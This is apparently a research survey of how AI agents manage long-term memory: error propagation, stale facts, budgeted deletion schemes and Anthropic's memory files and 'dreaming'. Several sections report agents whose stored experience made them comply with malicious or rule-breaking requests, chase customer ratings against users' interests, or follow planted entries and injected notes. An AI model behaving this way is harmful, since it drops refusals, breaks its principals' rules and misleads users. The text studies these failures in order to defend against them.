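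## Agents that store everything: copied errors, stale facts and weakened refusals

The simplest memory policy saves every episode and deletes nothing. It requires no training and destroys no evidence, but it can make agents less accurate. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this policy on three agents, and two were less accurate than the same agents with a small, fixed store.

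EHRAgent writes code that answers clinicians' questions about health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds. CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and names the type of attack. Each agent stores a task with its response. When a new task arrives, the agent adds the best-matching stored pairs to its prompt as examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

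### Copying the nearest example

To measure how closely the agents imitated their examples, Xiong and colleagues compared two similarities. Input similarity is how close the new task is to the stored one. For EHRAgent, it is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two questions. Output similarity is how close the new response is to the stored one. For code, it is the score from a plagiarism detector. For two paths $v_1$ and $v_2$, it is $\exp(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2)$, which is 1 when the paths are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

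As the stores filled up, the agents found closer matches, and their responses became more like the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which AgentDriver received the same examples as before, but with the correct paths in place of its own. It did better at once, and when it was storing everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time. The mistakes in its store were therefore reducing its accuracy.

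If the agent copies a mistake and saves the result, the store holds two examples of that mistake. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

### How far unchecked errors can spread

An invented model shows where this can lead. Suppose an agent reads one stored example before each task. It fails 10% of the time after a correct example and 90% of the time after a wrong one. In each round it saves all its responses, and these become the examples for the next round. If $e_k$ is the share of wrong examples in round $k$, then

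$$e_{k+1} = 0.1\,(1 - e_k) + 0.9\,e_k = 0.1 + 0.8\,e_k.$$

Now add a gate that accepts every correct response and catches 80% of the wrong ones. With a failure rate of $p_k = 0.1 + 0.8\,e_k$, the share of wrong examples becomes

$$e_{k+1} = \frac{0.2\,p_k}{0.2\,p_k + (1 - p_k)}.$$

| Round | Wrong examples, no check | Wrong examples, with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 3.2% |
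| 2 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 35% | 2.7% |
| Limit | 50% | 2.7% |

The store's error rate would approach 50% whatever its starting value, even zero, because the agent's own 10% failure rate keeps adding new errors. If the same agent fails on 30% of tasks without memory, it does worse with the unchecked store from the fourth round of tasks onwards. A real store would approach 50% more slowly because it keeps its old entries.

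### Checking entries on the way in and on the way out

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding entries to an agent's memory: add nothing to the initial store, add everything, add what a language model approved, or add only responses that agreed with the reference answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human checker. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks, with the final number of entries in brackets.

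| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Add what matches the reference | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

Adding everything clearly hurt the first two agents, but CIC-IoT Agent gave only three fewer correct answers out of 1,200. The strict check was best for all three agents. However, it requires the right answer to every task, which a deployed agent rarely has.

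The model's approval is the more realistic check. AgentDriver did worse with it than with no new entries at all. EHRAgent's accuracy nearly doubled, even though most of the 1,781 new entries the model approved must have been wrong, since the agent solved only about 750 of its 2,392 tasks. Removing some of the errors evidently helped a great deal. Perhaps code that gives the wrong answer to one question can also still be a useful example for another, a possibility the invented model above leaves out.

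Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deletion. One removes entries that the agent has rarely or never retrieved during the last few hundred tasks. The other looks at results. Once the agent has used an entry at least five times, the rule deletes it if the tasks that used it went badly on average. With the strict check, applying both rules cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 entries to 248 and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. (The published formula deletes an entry only if it fails both tests, but the small store makes sense only if failing either one is enough.)

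Similarity search kept returning many of the entries that the results rule removed, because they came from tasks that resembled the new one, even though those tasks needed a different response.

How well this rule works depends on the judge. For CIC-IoT Agent, the rule raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results. Xiong and colleagues explain that a judge with little knowledge of the task sometimes removes useful examples.

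### Facts that stop being true

An entry can also be correct when the agent saves it and become wrong later. Luo and colleagues point out that such knowledge often fails without warning because it still looks relevant. For example, a note that the API tests need Redis still closely matches a question about those tests after the project has dropped Redis.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with an agent that has to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40. The agent learns whether each choice worked, but it isn't told when the right tool changes. In one phase, the choices that used to succeed fail. The agent is a simple program with no language model, so that any difference in the results comes from the memory rules. These are the success rates in the phase after the reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

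| Memory rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Add everything | 0.210 |
| Overwrite with the latest success | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Overwriting old entries, a rule known as last-write-wins, was no better here than adding everything. The rule replaces an entry only when the agent has a new success to record. After the reversal, the agent follows the old entry to the old tool and fails, so it has no success to record and the entry stays in place for the next attempt. This is another case of Du's self-reinforcing error, like the note about skipping the API tests. An agent without memory sometimes picks the new tool.

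Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when such a store does more harm than good. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the search returns the outdated entry, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from entries that are still correct. The agent does worse than it would without memory if

$$\xi\eta > b.$$

For example, if the search returns the outdated entry 80% of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the loss is 40 percentage points, and the rest of the store has to add at least that much to make up for it.

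TEPA avoids the trap by counting failures as well as successes. Each entry has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, such as the tool to use. With $s$ results in its favour and $f$ against it, its estimated reliability is

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA revokes an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or when its success rate over recent results falls below 0.34. The second test matters most for well-established entries. After 20 successes, $q$ is about 0.95, and it would take 49 failures to bring it below 0.3. A revoked entry moves to an archive, where the search no longer finds it but an auditor can. This keeps the active store small, although the archive can keep growing.

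TEPA scored 0.950, failing two of 40 tasks. So few failures are hard to explain from these rules alone, because a new entry needs three supporting results before it takes effect and an agent without memory succeeds on fewer than a third of the tasks. Even a version that wiped its memory at exactly the right moment scored 0.812. TEPA may have gathered evidence for the new tool in an earlier phase, or received evidence that the overwrite rule could not use. Either would make the comparison exaggerate the benefit of revocation. The evidence that stale entries do harm is stronger, because Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same result with programs that read real files (0.203 for adding everything and 0.298 for no memory).

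### When overwriting works

In another test, the agent reads a list of facts, some of which replace earlier ones, and a language model answers questions about the current state. Overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, while keeping every fact scored 0.583. Overwriting works when the new fact is stated plainly, but it runs into problems when the agent has to infer the change from its own failures.

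Revocation also has limits. On the longest version of this test, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while an agent that added everything to memory scored 0.350. In a separate test with users' changing preferences, TEPA's best variant only matched an agent with no memory, though the paper's figures for the no-memory agent are inconsistent.

TEPA also needs keys that identify which entries are about the same thing. In the tests, a fixed scheme supplied them. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, the success rate after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Notes in ordinary English have no such scheme. "Start the project's services before running any tests" and "the tests no longer use Redis" conflict in practice, but assigning them the same key automatically would be difficult.

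*TEM* (2026) keeps every version of a fact and labels all but the latest as historical. It assigns the labels before the search selects anything, so if the search misses the newest version, the agent can still see that the one it found is out of date. It orders the versions by when the agent learned them, which may differ from when they became true.

Two other 2026 papers study how the model itself handles outdated facts. *STALE* (Chao, 2026) tests whether agents recognise that a stored memory is no longer valid, and proposes a prototype that does more of the revision when it writes a memory. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) rewards a model for using the current version of a fact and reports that this training narrows the gap.

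### Harmless experience and weaker refusals

A memory can also change which requests an agent refuses, even if its entries are accurate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. They then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

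| | No memory | With strategies | With strategies and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

With the strategies in context, a quarter of the responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. Warning the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals.

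Shao and colleagues found a different problem in decisions about customers and patients. They wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback on them, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new request. The agents often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was against the interests of the user or the company. One gave refunds nobody had asked for, and another offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. On average, seven models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases with memory, 51.4% with memory and the warning, and 0% without memory.

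The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the percentages measure how easily a misleading record can sway a model, not how often such records arise. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service gives some idea of how they can arise. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, behaved steadily until its unsafe responses jumped at round 60. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test used only ten requests at a time, but it illustrates how a single episode can change an agent's behaviour if it treats a customer's rating as proof of a good decision.

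### Was it the content or the length?

A longer prompt can affect a model whatever it contains, so the drop in refusals might have had little to do with the strategies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this on web and household tasks. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. One control replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of about the same length. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks on which the agent complied.

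| Model | No memory | With experience | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Most of the effect therefore came from the content. The control isn't perfectly neutral, because GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions and could include additional constraints, which may have made the agents more cautious. Unsafe compliance also rose in a separate experiment with a store that the agents built once and then left unchanged. It rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks, by amounts ranging from less than two points to more than ten.

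The stored lessons cover how to complete tasks but include little about when to stop. In one household example, the agent was asked to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The retrieved notes advised it to focus on the objects in the task and locate the target before acting on it. This advice is good for most chores, and a safety reviewer would have no reason to object to it. Annotators examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and they attributed most of them to action patterns like these. The rest mainly involved notes that helped the agent produce a correctly formatted plan.

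Retrieving more of these entries increased unsafe behaviour further. Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 steps. Its rate of unsafe responses rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. Checking each update might catch a sudden jump like the one after the refund, but a rise this slow calls for comparison with a fixed reference version.

When the agents also saved episodes in which they had refused harmful requests, their compliance with such requests rose much less. But they completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started refusing those too.

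### Three costs of growth

A growing memory store takes longer to search and can fill more of the prompt, but these are the easiest problems of growth to control. Zhou and colleagues timed a plain scan at 0.8 milliseconds with 100,000 entries and 4 milliseconds with a million, while looking up an entry by its key took less than half a microsecond. Both are much faster than a call to a language model, though a search by meaning takes more work than their scan. The number of tokens added to the prompt depends on how many entries the agent retrieves, so a developer can cap it without deleting anything.

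As a store grows, the search also has more wrong or outdated entries to return. A memory limit helps only if the system deletes those entries. EHRAgent did better with 248 well-chosen entries than with 1,012, but far worse with its original 100, so the number of entries is a poor measure of their value. Outsiders can also plant false or harmful entries in a store.

The change in behaviour is the hardest problem to limit, because it can happen with a small store and no false entries. Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved three items at each step in the main experiments, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent lost almost half its refusals after three rounds of work. A fact-checker could approve every entry, and ordinary task tests could show an improvement. To detect the change, testers need to give the agent a separate set of harmful requests, once with its current memory and once with a saved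 reference version.

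## CURATOR and TraceRetain: deciding what to delete under a fixed budget

Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that their agents rarely used or that led to poor results. A memory budget is stricter, because once the store is full, adding an entry requires deleting something, even if everything stored is useful.

If entry $m$ takes up $b(m)$ bytes and has value $v(m)$, the task is to choose the set $S$ with the greatest total value that fits the budget $B$:

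$$\max_{S} \sum_{m \in S} v(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in S} b(m) \le B.$$

Choosing the most valuable set of entries that fits a fixed budget is a knapsack problem. A common shortcut is to rank the entries by value per byte, then go down the list and keep each one that still fits. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Entry | Bytes | Value | Value per 100 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
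| The API tests need Redis | 200 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Start services before running tests | 100 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Steps for releasing a new version | 500 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Full log of a debugging session | 900 | 9 | 1.0 |

With a budget of 1,000 bytes, ranking by value alone keeps the log, which leaves room only for the rule about services, for a total value of 11. Ranking by value per byte keeps the other three entries, for the highest possible total, 15.

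With 700 bytes, the shortcut keeps the first two entries, worth 8, which leaves too little room for either of the others. The Redis note and the release steps would have filled the budget exactly and been worth 13. The loss can't exceed the value of the first entry that didn't fit, so it hardly matters in a store of many short notes.

A more serious problem is that an entry's value can depend on which other entries are kept. A second copy of the Redis note adds nothing, and a record of a decision may be useless without the search results behind it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) handles the second case when trimming an agent's context by removing an episode of exploration only after removing every action that depended on that episode.

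An entry's value also depends on future tasks. In *Learning What to Remember*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a reward that credits useful evidence and subtracts penalties for storage, missing evidence, repeated fetches and the use of stale information. They sum it over a whole sequence of tasks, because a policy that looks only one step ahead may discard what a later question needs. Because the later questions are unknown, they train a model on past interactions to predict which entries will serve as evidence. In practice this leads back to scoring each entry separately, and the result depends on how good the scores are.

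### How CURATOR values an entry

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, designed CURATOR for agents that run frozen models on robots and other small devices. Each entry gets a score for its value minus its likely harm, per byte:

$$\rho(m) = \frac{V(m) - \lambda H(m)}{b(m)}, \qquad V(m) = p(m)\,q(m)\,a(m).$$

The first factor, $p$, estimates how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry. CURATOR keeps no history of queries. It keeps a sketch, a running average of their embeddings, and updates it with each new query $\mathbf{q}$:

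$$\bar{\mathbf{q}} \leftarrow \phi\,\bar{\mathbf{q}} + (1-\phi)\,\mathbf{q}$$

An entry gets a high $p$ if it resembles the sketch more closely than other entries do. If $\phi$ were 0.9, the latest query would make up 10% of the sketch, and about 1% after 20 more queries.

The second factor, $q$, estimates how much the entry helps, without needing the right answers. The agent answers a question several times with the entry and several times without it, and CURATOR compares how well the answers agree. Suppose three of five answers agree when the agent doesn't have the entry, and all five agree when it does. Agreement rises from 0.6 to 1.0, so the entry's helpfulness for that question is 0.4. But answers can agree and still be wrong, and the false note about skipping the API tests could also make all five agree.

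The last factor, $a$, is the size of the original episode divided by the size of the stored entry. The score then divides by the entry's size again, so halving an entry's length quadruples the value part of its score. This strongly favours short lessons drawn from long episodes. A one-line instruction from a user gets no boost from $a$, because the stored entry is as long as the original.

The harm $H$ has two parts. One is high for very specific entries that are far from the agent's current tasks. The other rises with doubts about where an entry came from, and the designers fixed its weights in advance.

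### One score for three decisions

CURATOR ranks the entries by $\rho$ and keeps them in that order as the budget allows. If an entry doesn't fit, CURATOR tries shortening it before dropping it. Entries whose harm exceeds their value rank last, but the published procedure has no rule excluding them, so they stay if there is room.

It decides what to share with another agent by recalculating $p$ using that agent's sketch, so neither device has to reveal its queries. It sends an entry only if the new score is above a threshold and the entry isn't a near-duplicate of one it has already sent. The receiving agent then decides whether to trust the entry, accepting the sender's figures for $q$ and $a$ but calculating the retrieval probability and the harm itself.

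Wu and colleagues tested CURATOR mainly with Qwen2.5-3B, on sequences of household, navigation, memory and tool-use tasks in which later episodes conflict with earlier ones. They ran the main benchmark 15 times and simulated the other agents. They ran the trust test five times, with four planted entries in the shared memory. The comparison system kept every entry and sent every lesson to the other agents.

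| Decision | Measure | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Peak memory | 286.7 KB | 107.4 KB |
| Share | Data sent per round | 1,068 bytes | 454 bytes |
| Trust | Success rate of planted entries | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The reduction in memory comes from having a budget at all, since deleting the least recently used entries also brought the store down to 107 KB. Without the division by size in its score, CURATOR needed 258 KB to reach about the same accuracy, which is good evidence for ranking by value per byte. Without the score's check on origin, accuracy stayed the same but planted entries succeeded as often as before. Even with the check, their success rate is not guaranteed to be zero, because it reached 0.30 in a harder version of the test.

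The evidence that forgetting makes the agent more accurate is weaker. CURATOR solved 60.5% of tasks, compared with 52.8% for the agent that kept everything and 55.4% for one that deleted the least recently used entries. The best rival with a budget scored 58.6%, a difference from CURATOR that Wu and colleagues attribute to chance. The agent that kept everything used a search that favoured recent entries. With an exhaustive search of the same full store, it scored 62.1%, slightly more than CURATOR. Deletion may therefore have compensated for a poor search, although CURATOR used 37% of the memory, and the exhaustive search let every planted entry succeed.

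### TraceRetain: when the choice hardly matters

Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, asked when it matters which entries an agent deletes. His system, TraceRetain, stores whole episodes from ALFWorld's household tasks and keeps at most 50. It scores each one with a weighted sum,

$$s_i = w^\top \phi(m_i, t),$$

where $\phi$ describes entry $m_i$ at episode $t$. The features include whether the attempt succeeded and how efficiently, the entry's age, how often and how recently the agent retrieved it, how specific it is, how closely it resembles other entries, and how later tasks that used it turned out. When the store exceeds 50 entries, TraceRetain deletes the one with the lowest score. The limit counts entries rather than bytes, so size plays no part.

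Reddy set the weights $w$ by hand in one version. In the other, a program searched for the best weights by trying many sets on 20 tasks.

He ran 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini under normal conditions, then repeated them with a polluted store, adding three failed attempts at the same task after every real entry. The table gives the number of tasks solved and, in brackets, the share of retrieved entries that were relevant successes.

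| What the agent keeps | Normal store | Polluted store |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 88 | 88 |
| Everything | 99 (20.2%) | 95 (12.4%) |
| 50 entries, oldest deleted first | 97 (15.8%) | 94 (3.8%) |
| 50 entries, random deletion | 96 (17.7%) | not reported |
| 50 entries, TraceRetain with hand-set weights | 99 (16.1%) | 96 (15.4%) |
| 50 entries, TraceRetain with searched weights | 97 (16.9%) | 97 (16.6%) |

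In the normal store, memory helped, but the deletion method made no clear difference. Random deletion came within three tasks of the best method, and in a second run it tied with the hand-set version at 96. The agent already solved 88 tasks without memory, so any method had little room to improve on that. Reddy concludes that developers can use the simplest rule unless they know their data is noisy.

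The methods differed more clearly when the memory was polluted, at least in what they retrieved. Three quarters of the new entries were failures, so deleting the oldest first left only 12 or 13 real episodes among the 50. The failures had the same task descriptions as the real entries, so the search ranked them highly. TraceRetain could avoid them because its score penalises failure. The differences in tasks solved were still within the margin of error, and Reddy acknowledges that his score is well suited to this kind of noise.

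*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) suggests why simple rules are hard to beat. In a subset of LongMemEval, the agent had accessed the entries it needed about 1.9 times as often as typical ones, so a rule that deletes the least-used entries mostly spares them. The paper also compared several rules for picking the 30 least valuable entries in each store. Needed entries were picked 0.97 times as often as under random choice when the rule used an entry's estimated value to the store as a whole, and 0.68 times as often when it used the estimated effect of showing the entry to the model. CURATOR's measure of helpfulness is closer to the second kind of estimate.

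### A budget that shrinks and comes back

TraceRetain's limit only halved the store in the 100-task test. CURATOR was tested in seven environments with Qwen2.5-7B, under a budget that was cut in steps to a quarter of its original size and then restored. An agent that never had to delete anything averaged 58.8 points at the end.

| Method | Final score | Points lost since the start |
|---|---|---|
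| Random deletion | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Least recently used deleted first | 40.5 | 17.6 |
| Entries shortened in steps, never restored | 47.7 | 10.1 |
| CURATOR | 51.3 | 6.6 |
| CrystalMem | 57.4 | 0.5 |

Under this much pressure the choice of entries mattered a great deal, and CURATOR finished 11 points ahead of random deletion. But it still didn't return to its starting level when the space came back. Wu and Huang derive a minimum for the expected loss of any method that either keeps an entry whole or deletes it:

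$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \ge \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{deleted}} u_e\,(1 - p_e)$$

Here $u_e$ is what entry $e$ contributes and $p_e$ is the highest probability that the agent comes across the same information again. If ten deleted entries are worth half a point each and each has a 20% chance of turning up again, the expected loss is at least four points. Choosing better entries to delete lowers $u_e$, but the sum can't reach zero unless the deleted entries were worthless. The formula assumes that each deleted entry has a separate value. In a third of the measurements, the loss was smaller than the estimated minimum, so the assumption or the estimates are sometimes wrong.

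CrystalMem avoids this loss by shrinking entries in stages, from full to compressed to skeletal to a bare trace, before it deletes any. When the budget falls, it first makes the changes with the smallest penalty per byte saved. The penalty combines the usefulness lost now with the computing needed to rebuild the entry later. CrystalMem also records key phrases, names and outcomes. When space returns, the language model rewrites the entry from what remains, and CrystalMem accepts the new version only if it agrees with those records.

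The check rejected 7% of the entries rebuilt from the compressed form and 28% of those rebuilt from a trace. Without the check, the average score fell by 2.8 points. Compressing entries wasn't enough on its own. With no compute for rebuilding them, the agent lost 6.5 points, about as much as with CURATOR.

A language model writes the rebuilt entry as new text, and the check covers only what CrystalMem recorded. This may be good enough for a cooking strategy in ALFWorld, but an instruction can depend on its exact wording. If the budget applies only to the active store, it is safer to move the original to an archive, as TEPA does with revoked entries.

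Whether it helps to consolidate notes into shorter ones also depends on the budget. *Retain or Consolidate?* (Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that consolidation raised accuracy on LongMemEval by up to 48 percentage points under tight budgets, but keeping the original notes worked better under loose ones.

### The rule that is almost never needed

Suppose a store contains the instruction never to call the production database directly. The instruction matters on only one task in 1,000, but ignoring it on that task does 5,000 times as much damage as a failed test run. An ordinary note prevents a failed test run on one task in five. Measured in failed test runs prevented per task, the instruction is worth $5000/1000 = 5$ and the note $1/5 = 0.2$, so a value-per-byte rule with the right values would keep the instruction.

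A system that learns the value of each memory from experience has only estimates, which can be wrong for memories that rarely matter. Suppose an instruction matters in one of every 1,000 tasks. The chance that it never matters in the first 200 tasks is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, and in that case its measured value is zero. A score that counts only successes and failures also understates the value of an instruction that prevents a disaster, because the disaster would count as a single failure.

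CURATOR's formula scores such an instruction especially low because it doesn't resemble recent queries, changes few answers, and was short to begin with. If the instruction is also very specific, the formula counts its distance from current work as harm. TraceRetain's hand-set weights penalise old and unused entries. Reddy's tests, like MemCon's, wouldn't detect the loss of a safety rule.

*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that when the store kept only the most recent facts, recall of facts needed after a long delay fell to zero. Better search couldn't help because the facts were gone. Even with a perfect filter that kept irrelevant material out, recall at the longest delay was only 31.2%.

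*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selecting for task performance alone gradually removes safety-critical memories, and that lost ones return only if a person restores them. The first claim is plausible partly because safety rules often work by stopping the agent from finishing a task.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after losing a rule. Chen gave agents rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let them work until the software compacted their context, and then made a request that would break the rule. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% before compaction to 30% after it. There were no violations when the summary kept the rule, and the rate was 38% when the summary omitted it. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which models also learn in training.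 Losing a rule is therefore most harmful when it exists only in memory. Chen tested summaries rather than deletion by score, but both can leave the agent without the rule.

### Entries that no score can evict

The obvious solution is to exempt such entries from deletion. If $P$ is the set of protected entries, the system keeps all of $P$ and uses value per byte only to fill the remaining $B - b(P)$ bytes. Chen did something similar by putting the rules back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models.

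Protecting entries from deletion works only if they fit within the budget. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) defines a minimum safe budget as the total size of all safety rules and working procedures. The paper's system keeps both word for word and shortens or drops everything else. If the budget is below the minimum, the system reports "Unsafe" and stops so that someone can raise the budget or split the memory. In tests on real instruction files for coding agents, Claude Code's compaction prompt, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, preserved 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five. The paper's system preserved all of them at half the original size and 96% over repeated rounds.

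Those percentages count only the rules that a classifier recognised as rules, and a classifier can miss a rule phrased as a plain fact. When Zerhoudi and colleagues asked a model to label each entry by type, it recognised 62% of the safety rules worded like "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When they asked instead whether removing the entry could make some action unsafe, it recognised 90%. A memory that used the second question to decide what to protect would probably keep Joanna's fur allergy. It would still miss about one such fact in ten, so a person should mark the most important ones.

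A search can also miss a protected entry, so Zerhoudi and colleagues put every rule that applies to the topic ahead of the ordinary search results. With 20 results, this method returned 96% of the applicable rules, compared with 67% for a search by meaning alone.

Protected entries need their own limit. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) protects the system prompt, the task and the last five steps, and doesn't count them toward the budget. The total is therefore larger than $B$, and it has no fixed limit if users or agents can keep adding protected entries. An agent that could protect its own notes could also permanently keep the false note about skipping the API tests.

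Protecting an outdated rule can do harm. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested memory systems with policies that an organisation had withdrawn and replaced with stricter ones. One system, Graphiti, marked the old policy as no longer valid but still returned it by default. An authorised person therefore needs to be able to retire a protected entry, and search must then stop returning it as a current rule.

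## Claude's memory files and their offline revision

CURATOR and TraceRetain are research systems, whereas Anthropic sells agent memory as a product to developers who build on its Claude models. The product keeps memory in ordinary text files, which Claude reads and edits while it works. Between tasks, a separate process called dreaming can compare the files with the logs of past sessions and write a revised set.

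### Files that Claude edits as it works

The basic version is a tool that lets Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one folder. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude automatically receives an instruction to look through the folder before doing anything else, and to save its progress because its context may disappear at any moment. The files stay on the developer's systems. Claude requests each change and the developer's program carries it out, so the program can also refuse the change, log it or hold it for a person to approve.

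The developer has to build those checks, though. The documentation suggests limiting file sizes and deleting files that have gone unread for a long time. A developer who follows the second suggestion literally could lose the instruction never to call the production database, because that instruction may go unread for months. Deleting a folder also deletes everything in it, so undoing the command requires a backup.

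*Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic's announcement of the memory tool, reports a 39% improvement on the company's own set of search tasks when an agent had both the memory tool and context editing, which removes old tool results from the context window. Context editing alone gave a 29% improvement, so adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone.

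### Shared stores and their history

Anthropic also offers Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the harness. The agent sees a memory store as a folder. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that several sessions can share one store, and that one session can use up to eight stores. When an agent changes a file, the change appears in the other sessions that share the store without anyone approving it.

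The developer can make a store read-only when a session starts. The file system enforces this, so the agent can't edit the store. A read-only store is a good place for the production-database rule, but the agent still has to open the file to read the rule. It is safer to put the rule in the instructions that accompany the store, because the agent always sees them. These instructions can be up to 4,096 characters long.

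Stores are writable by default, and Anthropic warns that this creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that the model follows. Text on a web page could instruct an agent to save a false note, which the agent would then rely on in later sessions.

Every change saves a separate version of the file, which later edits can't overwrite. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log shows which agent and session a memory came from. The session records also show when an agent reads a file. If a session on Monday saves the false note about skipping the API tests and a developer notices on Thursday, the developer can trace the note to that session, find the later sessions that opened the file, and restore the earlier text. Restoring the file won't undo any untested code that those sessions committed.

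A developer restores an old version by fetching it and writing its content back. No single command does this, and it has to be done one file at a time, so returning a whole store to last week's state would take a script. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. A developer can erase the content of an old version, such as a leaked password, and keep the record of who changed it and when. Deleting the entire store also deletes its history.

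In June 2026, a store could hold 2,000 files of up to 100 kB each, for a total of 200 MB, or about 50 million tokens. A single file could be almost as large as CURATOR's whole store. When a store is full, the agent can edit existing files but can't add new ones, so it keeps its old notes and may fail to save a new lesson until someone clears space. CURATOR instead deletes old entries to make room.

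### What happens in a dream

Anthropic introduced dreaming, still a research preview, in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated or contradicted ones with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged. The job takes from minutes to a few hours. Its own transcript remains available, so an auditor can see what the model read and wrote.

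| Change | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude edits a file through the memory tool | When the developer's program carries it out | From the developer's own backups |
| An agent edits a shared store | At once | Write an old version back, usually within 30 days |
| A dream revises a store | When new sessions start using the new store | Return to the old store |

Developers can let memory update automatically or review changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the launch that they can also decide how often their agents dream.

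A dream is the easiest of the three changes to test before adopting, because the old and new stores exist side by side. A developer can run the same tasks with each store, and again with no memory, before switching. According to the documentation, developers should review the new store, but they aren't required to run such a test. A developer who only reads the new store could miss the problem Zhao and colleagues found, in which harmless-looking notes made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests.

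Switching stores can cause agents to lose memories. Anything they write to the old store after the dream has copied it will be missing from the new one. Switching back later loses whatever they have learned since the switch, unless someone copies it across. Developers can ask a dream to preserve certain content, but Anthropic explains that the process writes a new synthesis and generally doesn't follow instructions to change particular lines. Essential rules are safer in a separate store that no dream revises.

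The "latest value" rule is also risky for temporary changes, such as when a colleague uses a substitute for Redis for one afternoon. The full transcript may explain that the change is temporary, so the model has a chance to handle it correctly, unlike a program that compares only dates.

According to Anthropic's launch post, Harvey, which uses Managed Agents for legal work, found in its own tests that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. A sixfold rise is possible only if its agents completed less than about 17% of the tasks before, so the gain may have little bearing on agents that already work reasonably well.

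### The study of November 2026

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, presents the central difficulty as deciding what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. AgeMem's model faces a similar problem because it has to store facts before it receives the question.

IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on the study, lists four layers of memory. Session logs hold the raw record. Notes hold the information the model selected to save. Organised knowledge, such as a wiki, connects information by topic. Injected context is text that the harness gives the model at the start of a session.

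The last layer depends on correctly guessing which mem entries a task will need. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before it saw each task. Those six included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

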